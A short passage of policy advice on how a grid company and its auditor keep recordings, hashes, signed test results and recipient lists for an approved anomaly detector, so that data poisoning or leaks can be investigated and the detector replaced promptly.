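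- The grid company keeps raw recordings for at least a year, encrypted and offline, so that it can investigate poisoning. The intruders in Ukraine prepared for more than six months, so a shorter period could destroy the evidence.
- The grid company and the auditor keep hashes, signed results and the decision to approve the detector for 10 years. These prove what they tested without containing the detector itself.

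The grid company should also keep a list of everyone who has received each file, with their current contact details and the date by which they promised to delete it. Its contracts should require recipients to report a suspected leak within a day or two, even without proof that anyone took the data, because five months would be far too long to wait before replacing a detector.
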